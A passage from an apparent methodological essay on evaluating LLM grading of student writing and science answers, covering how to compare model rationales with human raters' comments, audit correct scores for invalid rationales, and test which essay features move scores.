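QWK rose in nine of the twelve cases, including all six for English and essays, where the rubrics have more parts. In biology, where scoring mostly means counting key elements, it fell for two of the three models. The preprint's abstract said the method "consistently" improves scoring, which the AAAI version softened to "predominantly". The text wrongly says GPT-4o's accuracy on essays rose by 26.9%. The table shows a fall from 0.280 to 0.269, so someone probably misread the new accuracy as an increase. The essay gains are large in relative terms, but the best essay result is still well below the preferred 0.70.

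Wang and colleagues checked the model's extraction forms against two trained annotators on a fifth of the science and biology answers. In science, the model matched the annotators' final verdict on whether an answer had a valid conclusion about 90% of the time, and their exact count of design improvements 72% of the time. So the forms were mostly accurate, at least for short answers. Wang and colleagues did not run this check on essays.

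Even when the form is accurate, the score may not depend on it. In the second step the model sees the whole answer again, so it could ignore the form and score as before. Wang and colleagues argue that the form constrains the model's reasoning, but they didn't test this. They could have changed "valid conclusion" from true to false on some forms, left the answers alone, and seen whether the scores fell. People also wrote the list of fields for each rubric by hand, which gave the two-step version an interpretation of the rubric that the one-step version lacked. That could also explain the higher agreement.

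Later work has similar limits. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models tended to agree more with human assessors of graduate students' writing when the models judged each criterion separately. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 1,500 narratives by students in grades 6 to 8. The prompts required the model to find evidence in the story and match it to the rubric before scoring. The most successful prompts also included example stories with an analysis of the evidence in each, and reached a QWK of 0.81 to 0.89, depending on the grade, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for prompts with ordinary scored examples.

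Asking the same model to reason step by step without the evidence rules produced lower agreement than asking for a score alone (a QWK of 0.50 to 0.55, compared with 0.63 to 0.64). More reasoning evidently isn't enough, and the instructions about evidence seem to matter. But the better prompts differed from the ordinary ones in several ways, so the gain may not come from finding evidence first. Xiong and colleagues also told the model to check whether copying, length or language errors could explain what it saw, but they measured only its scores.

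For a rubric like the one for the plastics experiment, a stricter method is to calculate the score with ordinary code. The rubric's levels amount to one point for a valid conclusion and one for each of up to two improvements. Code could add these up from the form without the model seeing the answer again, so the score would depend only on the form's contents. The model could still take a shortcut while filling in the form, for example by marking the conclusion as valid because the answer begins "My conclusion to this experiment is", as this student's did. Many essay criteria, such as persuasive reasoning, also offer nothing so simple to count.

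## Comparing model rationales with human raters' comments

Raters' comments give some idea of what they actually rewarded, which may differ from what the rubric told them to reward. A researcher can therefore compare a model's reasons for a score with a rater's comments on the same essay. But two human raters often give different reasons too, so a mismatch between a model and one rater means little until researchers know how closely raters' reasons match each other.

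### Schools of thought among readers

Readers without common training can disagree widely. In their ETS study *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers, who included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, chose from nine grades. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% got at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

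More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the preferences of individual readers. The rest came from general agreement about which papers were good and from five "schools of thought". The researchers found these schools with factor analysis, which identifies groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together more than general agreement would explain. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and "flavor".

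Researchers can detect from grades alone that graders use different criteria, but they need dozens of readers and hundreds of papers. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had only 20 readers and 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, and couldn't rule out that the groups were due to chance. A typical study of a language model has only one or two human raters, so it needs their comments to detect different criteria.

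### What trained raters do with a scale

Trained raters agree much better on scores. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, recorded four experienced raters thinking aloud as they scored 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They scored each text from 0 to 5 on task fulfilment, presentation, cohesion and grammar. The scores of any two raters correlated at between 0.71 and 0.91.

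Their reasons looked similar too. Of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring, 89% related to features that the rating scale mentions. But the raters could apply the same feature in very different ways. One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, and two candidates argued instead that they deserved to win it. The raters' reactions, with the task fulfilment scores that Lumley gives, were:

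| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Irrelevant (1) | Irrelevant (1) |
| Rater 2 | Doubtful relevance (2) | Doubtful relevance, but longer (3) |
| Rater 3 | Meaning unclear | Meaning unclear |
| Rater 4 | No problem with relevance | Irrelevant (2) |

Rater 1 called the first text "completely comprehensible", while Rater 3's only concern was that its meaning wasn't clear. The raters' training had covered relevance, and their written guidelines encouraged them to be tolerant about it.

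A rater may also settle on a score before finding a reason for it, so human rationales, like those of models, can be unfaithful. Rater 3 read a short text that seemed to match level 4 on the scale but felt too thin to her. The scale doesn't mention length or the number of ideas. "I feel like I can't give it a four," she said while scoring cohesion, and she looked for somewhere to take marks off. She cut the presentation score from 4 to 3 for a couple of spelling errors. Someone who saw only that reason would think she cared about spelling. Lumley concludes that raters form a complex impression of a text and use the scale's wording mostly to justify their scores.

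Lumley chose these atypical texts for their surprising scores, which would give the raters more to talk about, because he was more interested in the range of things raters do than in how often they do them. In *Assessing second language writing*, he also warns that think-aloud results need cautious interpretation. The study therefore can't show how often trained raters have the same reasons for a score, but it is a good argument against treating one rater's comments as the true reasons.

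A fair test of a model needs at least two human raters who comment on the same essays independently. The overlap between the two raters' reasons gives a human baseline, and the researcher can check whether the model's reasons overlap with each rater's about as much. Baumartz and colleagues applied the same logic to scores when they replaced one of the human raters with a model.

### Are models held to a standard that people fail?

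If human raters give different reasons for the same score and sometimes make up the reason afterwards, it can seem unfair to object when a model does the same. A school that trusts Rater 3 would need a further argument for rejecting the model.

The usual reply is that human differences vary from one rater to the next and can be averaged out, while a single model repeats its own on every student. The 1961 readers show how well averaging can work. If two readers typically correlate at 0.31, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the correlation between the average grades of two separate panels with k readers each:

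k × 0.31 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.31)

For panels of ten, this comes to 0.82. Panels of that size would give fairly stable grades even if their readers had no common standard. Averaging ten scores from one model for each essay removes only the random variation in its scoring, so if the model gives higher scores for vocabulary, the average will too.

Raters can also discuss and settle their differences, which teachers call moderation. Diederich wanted to make moderation easier. Critics, including Haswell, have called the 1961 study reductive. But Haswell now argues that Diederich later built a scale from the study's factors to give teachers who disagreed about a paper a "common vocabulary".

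I think this reply is partly right.

Most school essays have only one reader, whose preferences apply to the whole class for a year. Averaging scores doesn't remove a preference that most raters share. If many of them favour longer answers without saying so, as Rater 3 did, a panel will favour them too. Moderation doesn't always work either, since Lumley's raters had discussed relevance in training. A model's consistency also has an advantage, because anyone who discovers its bias knows roughly how it will affect the next essay's score and may be able to correct it.

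The reply's stronger point is about scale. A student who reasons well in a second language may have a teacher who marks her down for language one year and a teacher who doesn't the next. If all her schools use the same model, she gets the same treatment every year. Matching the human baseline is therefore not quite enough. If a model's reasons differ from a rater's as often as a second rater's would, but always because the model ignores counterarguments, that is worse than the same number of differences spread over many criteria. Researchers should therefore look at which reasons differ as well as how many.

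### Measuring the similarity of two rationales

Reading hundreds of rationales side by side takes a long time, so some researchers have a computer measure how similar they are. A program first turns each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, X and Y, is cosine similarity:

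cos θ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² · √Σ yᵢ²)

Cosine similarity treats each list of numbers as an arrow and compares the directions of the two arrows, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none of them has a plain label. An invented version with three labelled numbers shows how the calculation works:

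| Comment | Organisation | Vocabulary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The organisation is clear" | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "The organisation is confusing" | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| "The vocabulary is rich" | 0 | 3 | 1 |

For the first two comments, the top of the fraction is 9 + 0 − 1 = 8 and the bottom is √10 × √10 = 10, so their similarity is 0.80. The first and third comments have a similarity of only 0.10. The two comments on organisation score as similar although one praises the essay and the other criticises it. Real embeddings won't give these exact values, but they often show the same pattern, because comments on one topic share most of their words and context.

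### Seven models and one rater

In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) used this method on 30 emails by American college students learning Mandarin. The task came from the AP Chinese exam, which lets high-school students earn college credit. Students had to answer a friend who asked how the climate was changing where they lived and how this affected people's lives. Two certified AP raters scored each email from 0 to 6.

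One of the raters then gave seven models, all now old, the scoring guidelines and some graded examples, and had them score the emails and explain their scores. Some of the examples may have been emails that this rater had graded, which could have pulled the models towards the rater's standard. Hua and colleagues compared each model's rationale with this rater's rationale for the same email. The other rater's rationales weren't available.

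In the table, the number of emails behind each average is in brackets.

| | QWK with the rater | Similarity, same score | Similarity, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.865 | 0.452 (19) | 0.457 (11) |
| GPT-4 | 0.827 | 0.433 (16) | 0.479 (14) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.804 | 0.574 (18) | 0.622 (10) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.716 | 0.451 (14) | 0.581 (1) |
| o1 | 0.657 | 0.597 (15) | 0.610 (11) |
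| GPT-3.5 | 0.632 | 0.460 (14) | 0.544 (12) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.446 (12) | 0.421 (12) |

Hua and colleagues conclude that similarity between rationales was "consistently higher" when a model's score matched the rater's, but their figures don't support this. For six of the seven models, the average similarity was higher when the scores were one point apart, although the figure for Gemini 2.0 is based on a single email. The lowest similarity in the study, 0.20, came from a pair of rationales with matching scores, and the highest, 0.87, came from a pair whose scores differed.

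The samples are small, so this doesn't show that disagreeing about the score makes rationales more alike. Only GPT-3.5's gap looks larger than chance would produce, and one such gap among seven models isn't surprising. In all four models that had scores two points apart, the rationales for those scores were less similar than the rationales for matching scores. That fits the researchers' conclusion better, but it involves only 14 pairs of rationales, and for Claude the difference was 0.002. The most reasonable reading is that, in this sample, whether the scores matched was almost unrelated to whether the rationales were similar.

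Across models, closer score agreement with the rater also did not go with more similar rationales. GPT-4o had the best score agreement, but its rationales were much less similar to the rater's than those of o1, whose score agreement was among the worst. The correlation between the seven models' rankings by QWK and by the similarity of their score-matched rationales is −0.11.

The study has no human baseline for rationales, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-4o scored for different reasons. The two raters' scores had a QWK of 0.874, so GPT-4o agreed with the first rater about as well as the second rater did. But without the second rater's rationales, it is unclear whether 0.452 is low, because two certified raters might not have reached a higher figure.

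Hua and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of score-matched rationales in two dimensions. The rationales for the best emails clustered together, and those for the worst were more spread out. The researchers see the tight clusters as a sign that the models shared the rater's reasoning. But the pattern could also arise because the guidelines describe a 6 with a few stock phrases that any grader can repeat, such as rich vocabulary and minimal errors, while weak emails go wrong in many different ways.

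### What the similarity figures leave out

The study's text cleaning made it even harder to tell praise from criticism. Before computing the embeddings, Hua and colleagues removed common words using a list from the Natural Language Toolkit, a programming library. The standard English list includes "not" and "no". Unless the researchers edited it, "The ideas are connected" and "The ideas are not connected" would both have become "ideas connected", with a similarity of exactly 1.

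The cleaning step also deleted every character outside the basic English set, including any Chinese quoted in a rationale. Suppose a rater wrote that a student "uses 气候 correctly but confuses 的 and 得". The first word means "climate", and the other two are particles that sound alike. After cleaning, the comment would read "uses correctly confuses". On a language exam, the deleted words are evidence of whether the rater and the model pointed out the same mistake.

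The remaining text was largely grading vocabulary, which the rater and the models shared because they used the same guidelines. Some of the similarity would therefore appear even between rationales for different emails. A simple control is to compare the model's rationale for one email with the rater's rationale for another that got the same score. If the similarity hardly falls, the method mostly measures how people and models write rationales, and o1's lead over GPT-4o may only mean that o1 writes more like this rater.

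### Coding comments by criterion

A more informative method is to break each rationale into separate comments and record which criterion each comment concerns, whether it is praise or criticism, and what evidence it cites. This takes more work than computing cosine similarity, but a reader can check every step.

Suppose that two teachers and a model each give the earlier invented essay on school hours a 4 and make three comments.

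| Criterion | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Praise: first sentence | Praise: first sentence | Praise: first sentence |
| Examples | Praise: tired students | | Criticism: tired students |
| Counterarguments | Criticism: working parents | Criticism: working parents | |
| Grammar | | Criticism: run-on sentence | |
| Vocabulary | | | Praise: "detrimental to" |

One way to measure overlap is to divide the number of reasons two graders share by the number of different reasons they give between them. The teachers share two of their four different reasons, the praise for the position and the criticism about working parents, so their overlap is 0.50. Teacher 1 and the model share only one of five, the praise for the position, so their overlap is 0.20. The model's overlap with Teacher 2 is also 0.20, so on this one essay it falls well below the human baseline of 0.50.

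If the researcher recorded only the criteria, Teacher 1 and the model would appear to share two out of four, position and examples. Their overlap would be 0.50, the same as between the teachers, even though they disagreed about whether the example about tired students was good. Cosine similarity has the same problem, but here the table shows where it comes from.

The evidence graders cite matters when they make the same judgement about different parts of an essay. If both teachers had praised the examples, but one meant the tired students and the other meant a comparison with a nearby school, a strict count would treat these as different reasons, while a looser count would treat them as the same. Both counts are worth reporting, since many disagreements about evidence are minor.

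One essay with three comments from each grader proves very little, so a real study would need many score-matched cases. It should compare comments only within those cases, because graders who give different scores will also differ in how much they praise and criticise. The researcher should also repeat the control from the previous method by comparing comments on different essays with the same score. Most essays that get a 4 probably take a clear position, so graders will often share that reason even if they haven't read the same essay.

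The coders' decisions also need checking. Lumley had a second person code a portion of his raters' comments, and the two agreed on 94% of 300 decisions. Ideally the coders shouldn't know which comments came from a model, though they will often be able to tell from the style. A partial fix is to have one person shorten every comment to a plain phrase before another codes it.

The hardest problem is interpreting what a rater leaves out. A teacher who doesn't mention grammar may have ignored it or may have thought it was fine. In *Teaching Experience and Evaluation of Second-Language Students' Writing*, Shi, Wang and Wen partly addressed this by asking 46 English teachers in China to justify each score with three comments. A fixed number stops one grader from appearing to have more reasons by writing more, but it leaves out any fourth reason a teacher might have given.

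Even perfect coding compares only the reasons that graders state. If Rater 3 and a model both mentioned spelling errors, they would count as sharing a reason, even if she had lowered the score because the text was thin. Two graders can also make the same false comment.

### Comments on graduate students' writing

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) had enough human assessors to compare them with each other as well as with models. It used 141 literature reviews by 51 graduate students in Canada who were writing in a second language. The assessors had scored the reviews on nine criteria, such as citation, coherence and grammar, each on a 10-point scale. The main comparison included the three assessors who had scored the most reviews, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since replaced.

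The assessors' scores almost always agreed more with each other than with a model's. The models' scores also agreed more with each other than with people's, by a larger margin. This weakens the case for averaging several models to keep a single model from repeating its own preferences. If the models have similar preferences, averaging their scores will reduce the influence of those preferences less than averaging the same number of people's scores would. This finding concerns scores, though, and the comments are more direct evidence of reasons.

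| | Share of criteria with a comment | Share of comments that name a problem | Problems per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor B | 24% | 97% | 3.8 |
| Assessor C | 100% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Assessor F | 90% | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, all criteria in one prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, a separate prompt for each criterion | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |

Of the human assessors, Assessor B usually wrote nothing but listed several problems when they did comment. The other two commented on nearly everything, and over a third of their comments named no problem. The models' comments named a problem every time, even though the prompt made comments optional. A student who received only a model's comments would never learn that she had done something well enough to need no correction.

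People tended to write more, or name more problems, on technical criteria such as citation, grammar and academic vocabulary. When the models had a separate prompt for each criterion, they offered more corrections than people did on most of the less technical criteria, such as the logic of the structure. The study suggests that people comment less on these because explaining such judgements takes more effort. If so, researchers would be wrong to treat a missing comment about structure as a sign that the assessor didn't care about it.

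Human and model scores for the use of connectors, such as "however" and "therefore", showed some of the worst agreement. Human raters can find this criterion awkward too. Lumley describes a rater who thought a text's ideas flowed well but still felt the writer should have joined the sentences. He suspects raters look for conjunctions because they need something visible to justify a score. Coding the comments on connectors could show whether the models and the assessors based their scores on different features of the essays or judged the same features more or less harshly.

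The researchers automated part of this coding by having a language model extract each problem from a comment and classify whether it pointed to a specific part of the essay, made a suggestion or gave a concrete correction. Two people checked samples of the model's work and found it mostly accurate, so a similar program could probably code praise and evidence in a large study. But the researchers left comparing the problems themselves to future work. If a person and a model each found two problems with a student's citations, we can't tell from the counts whether they were the same two.

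The counts also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o named about two problems per comment when one prompt covered all nine criteria, and about six when each criterion had its own prompt. The other two models showed similar increases, but all three models' scores changed much less. The additional problems may well be real, but GPT-4o gave much the same scores without mentioning them.

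## Checking correct scores for wrong or irrelevant rationales

Checking each comment against the essay reveals when a rater and a model have made the same false comment, which comparing their comments would miss. It also works when the raters left only scores. The check is most useful when the scores match, because nobody would otherwise have a reason to look again.

### The audit

The researcher draws a random sample of student work that the model and human graders scored exactly the same. Random sampling makes it possible to estimate how often the rationales are invalid, while hand-picked cases are useful only as illustrations. Two trained people who know the subject then separately judge whether each rationale is valid, using the student's text and the rubric. False statements about either the subject or the student's work count against a rationale.

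The coders need to agree in advance on how to classify a rationale with four true sentences and one false one. A strict rule would classify it as invalid, while a looser rule would do so only if the true sentences didn't support the score on their own. Reporting the rate of invalid rationales under both rules shows how much the rate depends on the choice of rule.

In an invented example, a model scores 200 answers and gives 160 of them the same score as a human rater, so its accuracy is 80%. Two coders check a random 80 of the 160 and judge 60 of the rationales valid. The estimated share of all answers with both a right score and a valid rationale is

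160/200 × 60/80 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The 60% is an estimate because the coders checked only half of the matched cases. For these 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 65%. For new answers of the same kind, the interval would be roughly 51% to 69%, since the share of matching scores would vary too.

The coders' own agreement belongs in the report as well. Suppose that before any discussion they both called 56 rationales valid and 14 invalid, and split evenly over the other ten, so that each called 61 valid. They agreed on 87.5% of the rationales, but two people who called 61 of 80 valid at random would agree on 63.8%. Cohen's kappa, a simpler relative of QWK, corrects for this:

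(0.875 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638) = 0.65

That is decent but not excellent. If the coders then resolve the ten disagreements as four valid and six invalid, they get the 60 in the example.

The rate also depends on which answers are in the sample. It is hard to write a bad rationale for giving a blank answer 0, so a sample with many blanks will make the model look better than it is. Breaking down the results by score level shows this effect. If the raters wrote comments, the coders should judge some of those too, since human rationales won't all pass.

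Looking only at correct answers has a precedent outside grading. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, had 117 people rate explanations for qualities such as plausibility and completeness, and included only explanations that came with a correct answer. But a rationale can sound plausible and still describe something the student never wrote, so the coders need the student's text.

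### How a rationale can fail

A model could go wrong in at least six ways when justifying its score of 4 for the invented essay on school hours. The essay has two good examples but doesn't answer the objection about working parents.

| Failure | Invented rationale |
|---|---|
| Evidence the student never wrote | Praises her for citing a survey on sleep |
| Subject-matter error by the model | Marks her down for claiming that teenagers' body clocks tend to run late, which is true |
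| Wrong criterion | Marks her down for not treating both sides equally, when the rubric asks for a position |
| Irrelevant feature | Praises "detrimental to", when the rubric gives no credit for vocabulary |
| Two errors that cancel | Misses one of her examples, but credits her with a reply to working parents |
| Generic praise | "A clear, well-organised essay that could be developed further" |

A generic rationale may be completely true, but it doesn't explain the score because it would support a 3 or a 5 equally well. Coders can test for this by attaching the rationale to an essay with a different score and checking whether it still fits.

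Most of the real examples below are from science and mathematics. In *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score short answers by American students and explain each score. They gave it a list of key elements that a good answer could contain. When its score differed from the human one, they could give it the human score and ask for a new rationale. The new rationales therefore accompany matching scores by design, and some that the paper presents as improvements look doubtful.

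One question asked what else students would need to know to repeat an experiment with vinegar. A student answered that the data should include how much of the solution was poured, and whether the rocks weighed the same at the start. ChatGPT gave this 1 point for the amount of solution, but the human score was 0. When given the human score, ChatGPT wrote that the answer "describes little or no accurate or relevant information". This new rationale, which Li, Gui and colleagues treat as a correction, seems to be false, because the first key element listed for the question is how much vinegar went into each container. The rater may have had some reason not to accept "solution". The rationale is also generic enough to go with any answer that got 0.

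Subject-matter errors can be harder to judge. A student wrote that an enzyme opens the cell membrane in both active and passive transport. ChatGPT gave the answer 2 points, marking the enzyme claim wrong for active transport but accepting it for passive transport. When told the score was 3, it no longer marked the claim wrong and quoted it as part of a correct answer. The new rationale may be acceptable if the rubric gives the point only for knowing which process needs energy. A coder would need to know both the biology and the rubric to decide.

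In another rationale, ChatGPT gave 1 point for a piece of information and then called it irrelevant to repeating the experiment. ChatGPT applied the wrong criterion here, because the points are for information that the experimenter needs.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from newer models, which scored 224 handwritten answers to high-school mathematics problems. One student named the law of cosines and then wrote down the sides of a triangle without any of the algebra. Gemini 3 Pro gave the answer 14 out of 14, on the grounds that naming the law "implies this step was performed". The expert gave it 9. On a different problem, Gemini called a fragment of a derivation an "efficient alternative" to the standard method and gave it 7 out of 14. The expert gave it 1, because the rubric awards points for required steps and most of them were missing. Gemini's score differed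 from the expert's in both examples, so the examples show that a current model makes such mistakes but not how often the mistakes accompany a correct score.

### Errors that cancel

Errors that cancel are the only failure in the table that makes scores match. In *Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees for Generating Rationale*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 decide separately whether an answer contained each key element, and a program calculated the score from these decisions. On some questions, different sets of key elements led to the same score, so errors could cancel.

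Suppose a question has six key elements worth a point each, and a student's answer contains two of them. A model that misses one of these and wrongly credits another will still give 2 points. If it judges each element independently, the chance of this depends on how accurate it is:

| Accuracy on each element | Score matches | Matching scores with wrong elements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 9% |
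| 80% | 40% | 34% |

With 80% accuracy on each element, about a third of the correct scores are based on the wrong elements. Real errors won't be independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why checking a model's count isn't enough. Wang and colleagues reported matching counts of design improvements, some of which could have come from different improvements.

### Using a correct score as a sign of a good rationale

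Li, Gui and colleagues had no reference rationales, so they assumed that a rationale supports the score if the score is correct. They borrowed this assumption from earlier work on training models to reason, which had focused on arithmetic. It is riskier in grading, because a wrong method will rarely produce the right answer to a long calculation, but someone who guesses scores from 0 to 3 at random will be right about a quarter of the time. In the invented audit, the assumption would mean accepting an estimated 40 invalid rationales among the 160 matched cases.

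The researchers used the rationales to train a smaller model. It improved on ChatGPT only in scoring, reaching an average QWK of 0.72 compared with ChatGPT's 0.64.

People also checked whether each rationale correctly identified the key elements in the student's answer, and whether the score fitted the rubric and the elements the rationale listed. The paper calls the second criterion "faithfulness", but it is part of what validity means here. Both models did worse on the first criterion, so they seem to have had more trouble reading the answers than adding up the points. The second is also easier to meet, because a rationale that credits two elements and awards 2 points can pass even if the student wrote neither.

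The smaller model did considerably better than ChatGPT on both criteria, which suggests that the training improved its rationales as well as its scores. But the evaluation mainly compared the two models, and that comparison doesn't measure what share of correct scores had valid rationales. The annotators had some training for the task but no background in exam marking, which Li, Gui and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

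A human score can also be wrong. One answer in the set has a human score of 3, but its full text is "In order to replicate this procedures, you would need to". ChatGPT gave it 0. Part of the answer may have been lost after the rater saw it. A model that gave it a 3 would count as accurate, but no truthful rationale could support that score. Coders therefore need a way to record that the human score is wrong.

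Li, Xu and colleagues trained a model to prefer rationales that led to the human score over rationales that didn't. If several rationales led to the right score, a language model chose the best one. The trained model's average QWK was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the 2023 system on the same six sets of answers. Human evaluators also judged its rationales better, and the paper reports that rationales from earlier methods often contained made-up information. The results are encouraging, but the models are now old, and many correct scores can still have bad rationales even when rationales are better on average.

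Checking the rationales behind correct scores is expensive. Public rationale data is scarce and annotation costs a lot, so researchers usually rely on model-written rationales. *AERA Chat*, a platform for inspecting and annotating rationales, was created partly for these reasons.

There is little evidence for essays. In *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, Chu, Kim and colleagues have a language model write a rationale for each trait of an essay, then use these rationales to help a smaller model score it. The method is meant to improve scores, and better scores can't show that the rationales are true. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) describes work on science answers and essays in which rubric-based prompts and explanations can make feedback more transparent and align it with human criteria. An audit of essays that the model and human graders scored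 the same would test that claim directly.

The rates for science answers probably don't carry over to essays. A coder can check a three-sentence answer for a list of key elements fairly quickly, but "persuasive reasoning" in a long essay is much more open to interpretation, so coders will probably agree less. An audit that doesn't report how often they agreed could make its rate look more reliable than it is.

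### Finding the error and still scoring too high

A model can also get the explanation mostly right and the score wrong. In two of the four cases that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini 3 Pro named the student's key error but gave far more points than the expert did.

One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then work with the result. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labeled this a "Major Error" but gave credit for the later steps because they followed logically from the wrong function. It awarded 11 out of 14 points. The expert awarded 2 because, under the rubric, the mistake invalidated most of the later work.

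Another student tried to show that a sequence was geometric by checking only its first few terms, and later left out a term when adding up a series. Gemini flagged both problems. It took off one point for the missing proof and three for the sum, giving 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

In both cases Gemini and the expert disagreed about how much an error should lower the score. Mao and colleagues attribute this more to scoring policy than to error detection. A coder who checked only whether the model had found the main mistake would accept both rationales, although neither supports its score under the rubric. The rationales would still be useful feedback, because students would learn what they had done wrong. When a score is correct but its rationale is invalid, the student gets the right score without useful feedback.

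These cases were hand-picked, but large disagreements were common. The four models tested matched the expert's score on 26% to 38% of answers. When a second person scored 50 of the answers, the two people gave the same score on 82% of them and never differed by two or more points. Gemini's score differed from the expert's by two or more points on 28.7% of answers, or 64 in all. Mao and colleagues reviewed these 64 disagreements and attributed 26 to differences in how severely a mistake was penalized.

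Better instructions didn't obviously help. Telling Gemini to verify its work before scoring raised the share of large disagreements to 34.8%. When given two graded answers to the same problem, it still matched the expert's score exactly less than 40% of the time. It did much better on answers written by other language models, matching the expert on 67.6% of them. An audit should therefore use real students' work. The study covers only 14 problems, and results may differ in other subjects.

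### Tracing scores to rubric criteria

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, say that every score should be traceable to explicit rubric criteria. They tested six versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on a discrete mathematics exam with seven questions and about 28 students. But all five of their measures compare the models' scores with human ones, so the study did not measure how often a score could be traced to the rubric.

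Their results show where that information would help. They tried a strict prompt and a "liberal" one that allowed more credit for partly correct reasoning. The liberal prompt brought every model's scores closer to the human ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's average error, for example, fell from 2.29 points per question to 1.87. The model may have started recognising the same partial reasoning as the human graders, or it may simply have given more points, which would reduce the error of any grader that had been too harsh.

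The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended weakly support the second explanation. Its average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so it separated strong students from weak ones less well. With 28 students, a drop in correlation of this size could be due to chance.

Checking the rationales would help decide between the explanations. Sapkota and Murshed warn that a liberal prompt can lead the model to reward reasoning that isn't in the answer, and recommend that it give credit only when it can point to a supporting passage. If coders found supporting passages for most of the extra points, the first explanation would be more plausible.

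They also propose a checklist for instructors to use in checking whether the rationale cites the student's actual reasoning and whether the feedback is mathematically correct. These are good checks for an audit, but instructors apply them only to flagged responses. In the proposed system, a model compares groups of answers and flags problems such as low confidence, unsupported feedback or unequal treatment of similar work. This could catch a correct score with a bad rationale, which comparing scores can't. It would probably miss a confident rationale based on a misreading that the checking model also accepts.

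### Feedback, appeals and undisputed scores

In the invented audit, the model and the rater disagree on 40 of the 200 answers. Of the 160 on which they agree, an estimated 40 have invalid rationales. A school that sends only disputed scores to a second reader will miss these rationales. ETS's rule of calling in a second person when e-rater and a rater disagreed has the same limitation. So does the review of Gemini's large disagreements with the expert, which left out the roughly 84 answers that Gemini scored exactly as the expert did.

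A better model doesn't solve the problem of invalid rationales going unnoticed. As its scores improve, fewer are disputed, so people read fewer of its rationales. Among the scores that match human ones, the share with invalid rationales could stay the same or even rise.

Suppose a student explains two of three key elements in a science answer, and the model credits her with one of these and with the one she left out. She gets the right score but also gets feedback to add an element she already explained, and she never learns which one was missing. If her teacher uses the model's output to decide what to reteach, the class may spend the lesson on the wrong topic.

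Appeals are unlikely to reveal a wrong rationale behind a correct score, because students mostly appeal when they think a score is too low. If a student does complain that the rationale is false, someone will re-mark the answer, arrive at the same score and close the case. A fairer procedure would let students challenge the rationale separately and have it corrected even if the score doesn't change.

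Schools can also read a random sample of undisputed work. If a quarter of the matching scores have invalid rationales, a sample of ten matched cases will include at least one about 94% of the time. Ten cases are therefore usually enough to detect a problem that common, but far too few to estimate how common it is.

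## Testing which features of an essay move the score

A model's rationale can pass an audit even if it had no effect on the score. Researchers can instead find out what the model rewards in two ways, both of which look at how its scores vary with the essays.

One method uses existing scores. The researcher measures features of each essay, such as its length and number of spelling mistakes, and checks which go with high scores from people and which go with high scores from the model. A second method needs new essays. The researcher copies an essay, changes one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible, and has the model score both versions. The changed copy is called a counterfactual essay. If its score differs from the original's by more than random variation would explain, the edit caused the difference. Researchers can't draw that kind of conclusion from existing scores, because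 features vary together in real essays.

### What correlations can show

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) used the first method on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now very old. The essays came from ASAP, a public collection of American school writing. One set contained 1,783 letters to a newspaper about the effects of computers, and two people scored each letter from 1 to 6. The first two columns below show how strongly the scores for these letters correlated with length and with the number of misspellings. The third is a calculation explained underneath.

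| | Length | Misspellings | Misspellings, at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| Human rater 2 | 0.75 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Llama 2 | 0.66 | 0.04 | −0.33 |

(The third column assumes that length and misspellings correlate at 0.4, a figure invented for the example.)

Going by the second column, people slightly prefer essays with more misspellings. Kundu and Barbosa suggest that human graders may have trouble spotting errors and marking them down consistently. But these are counts of mistakes, and a longer essay has more room for them. A partial correlation estimates how scores vary with misspellings among essays of the same length:

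(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

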